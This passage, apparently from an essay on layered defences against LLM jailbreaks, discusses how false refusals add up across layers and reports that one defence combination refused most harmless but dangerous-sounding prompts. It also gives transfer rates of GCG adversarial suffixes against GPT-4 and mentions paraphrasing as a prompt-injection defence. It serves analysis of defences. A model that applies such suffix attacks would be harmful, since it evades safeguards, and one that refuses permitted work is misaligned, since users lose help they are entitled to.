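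False refusals also add up. If one layer wrongly refuses 2% of harmless prompts and another refuses 5%, together they could refuse nearly 7%. Zhang and colleagues' most effective combination, SemanticSmooth with decoding, refused most of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

Experiments on research systems give little evidence about which layers commercial services use. In 2023, Robey and colleagues sent GPT-4 a set of GCG suffixes made on Vicuna, and 5.6% of them worked. Zou and colleagues had reported 34.5% about two months earlier. Robey and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation was that OpenAI had patched something. An outsider would see much the same drop whether OpenAI had retrained the model, added a filter or started altering prompts.

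*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* shows that Google has considered paraphrasing as an extra layer of defence, but it is not evidence that Google uses paraphrasing in its products.
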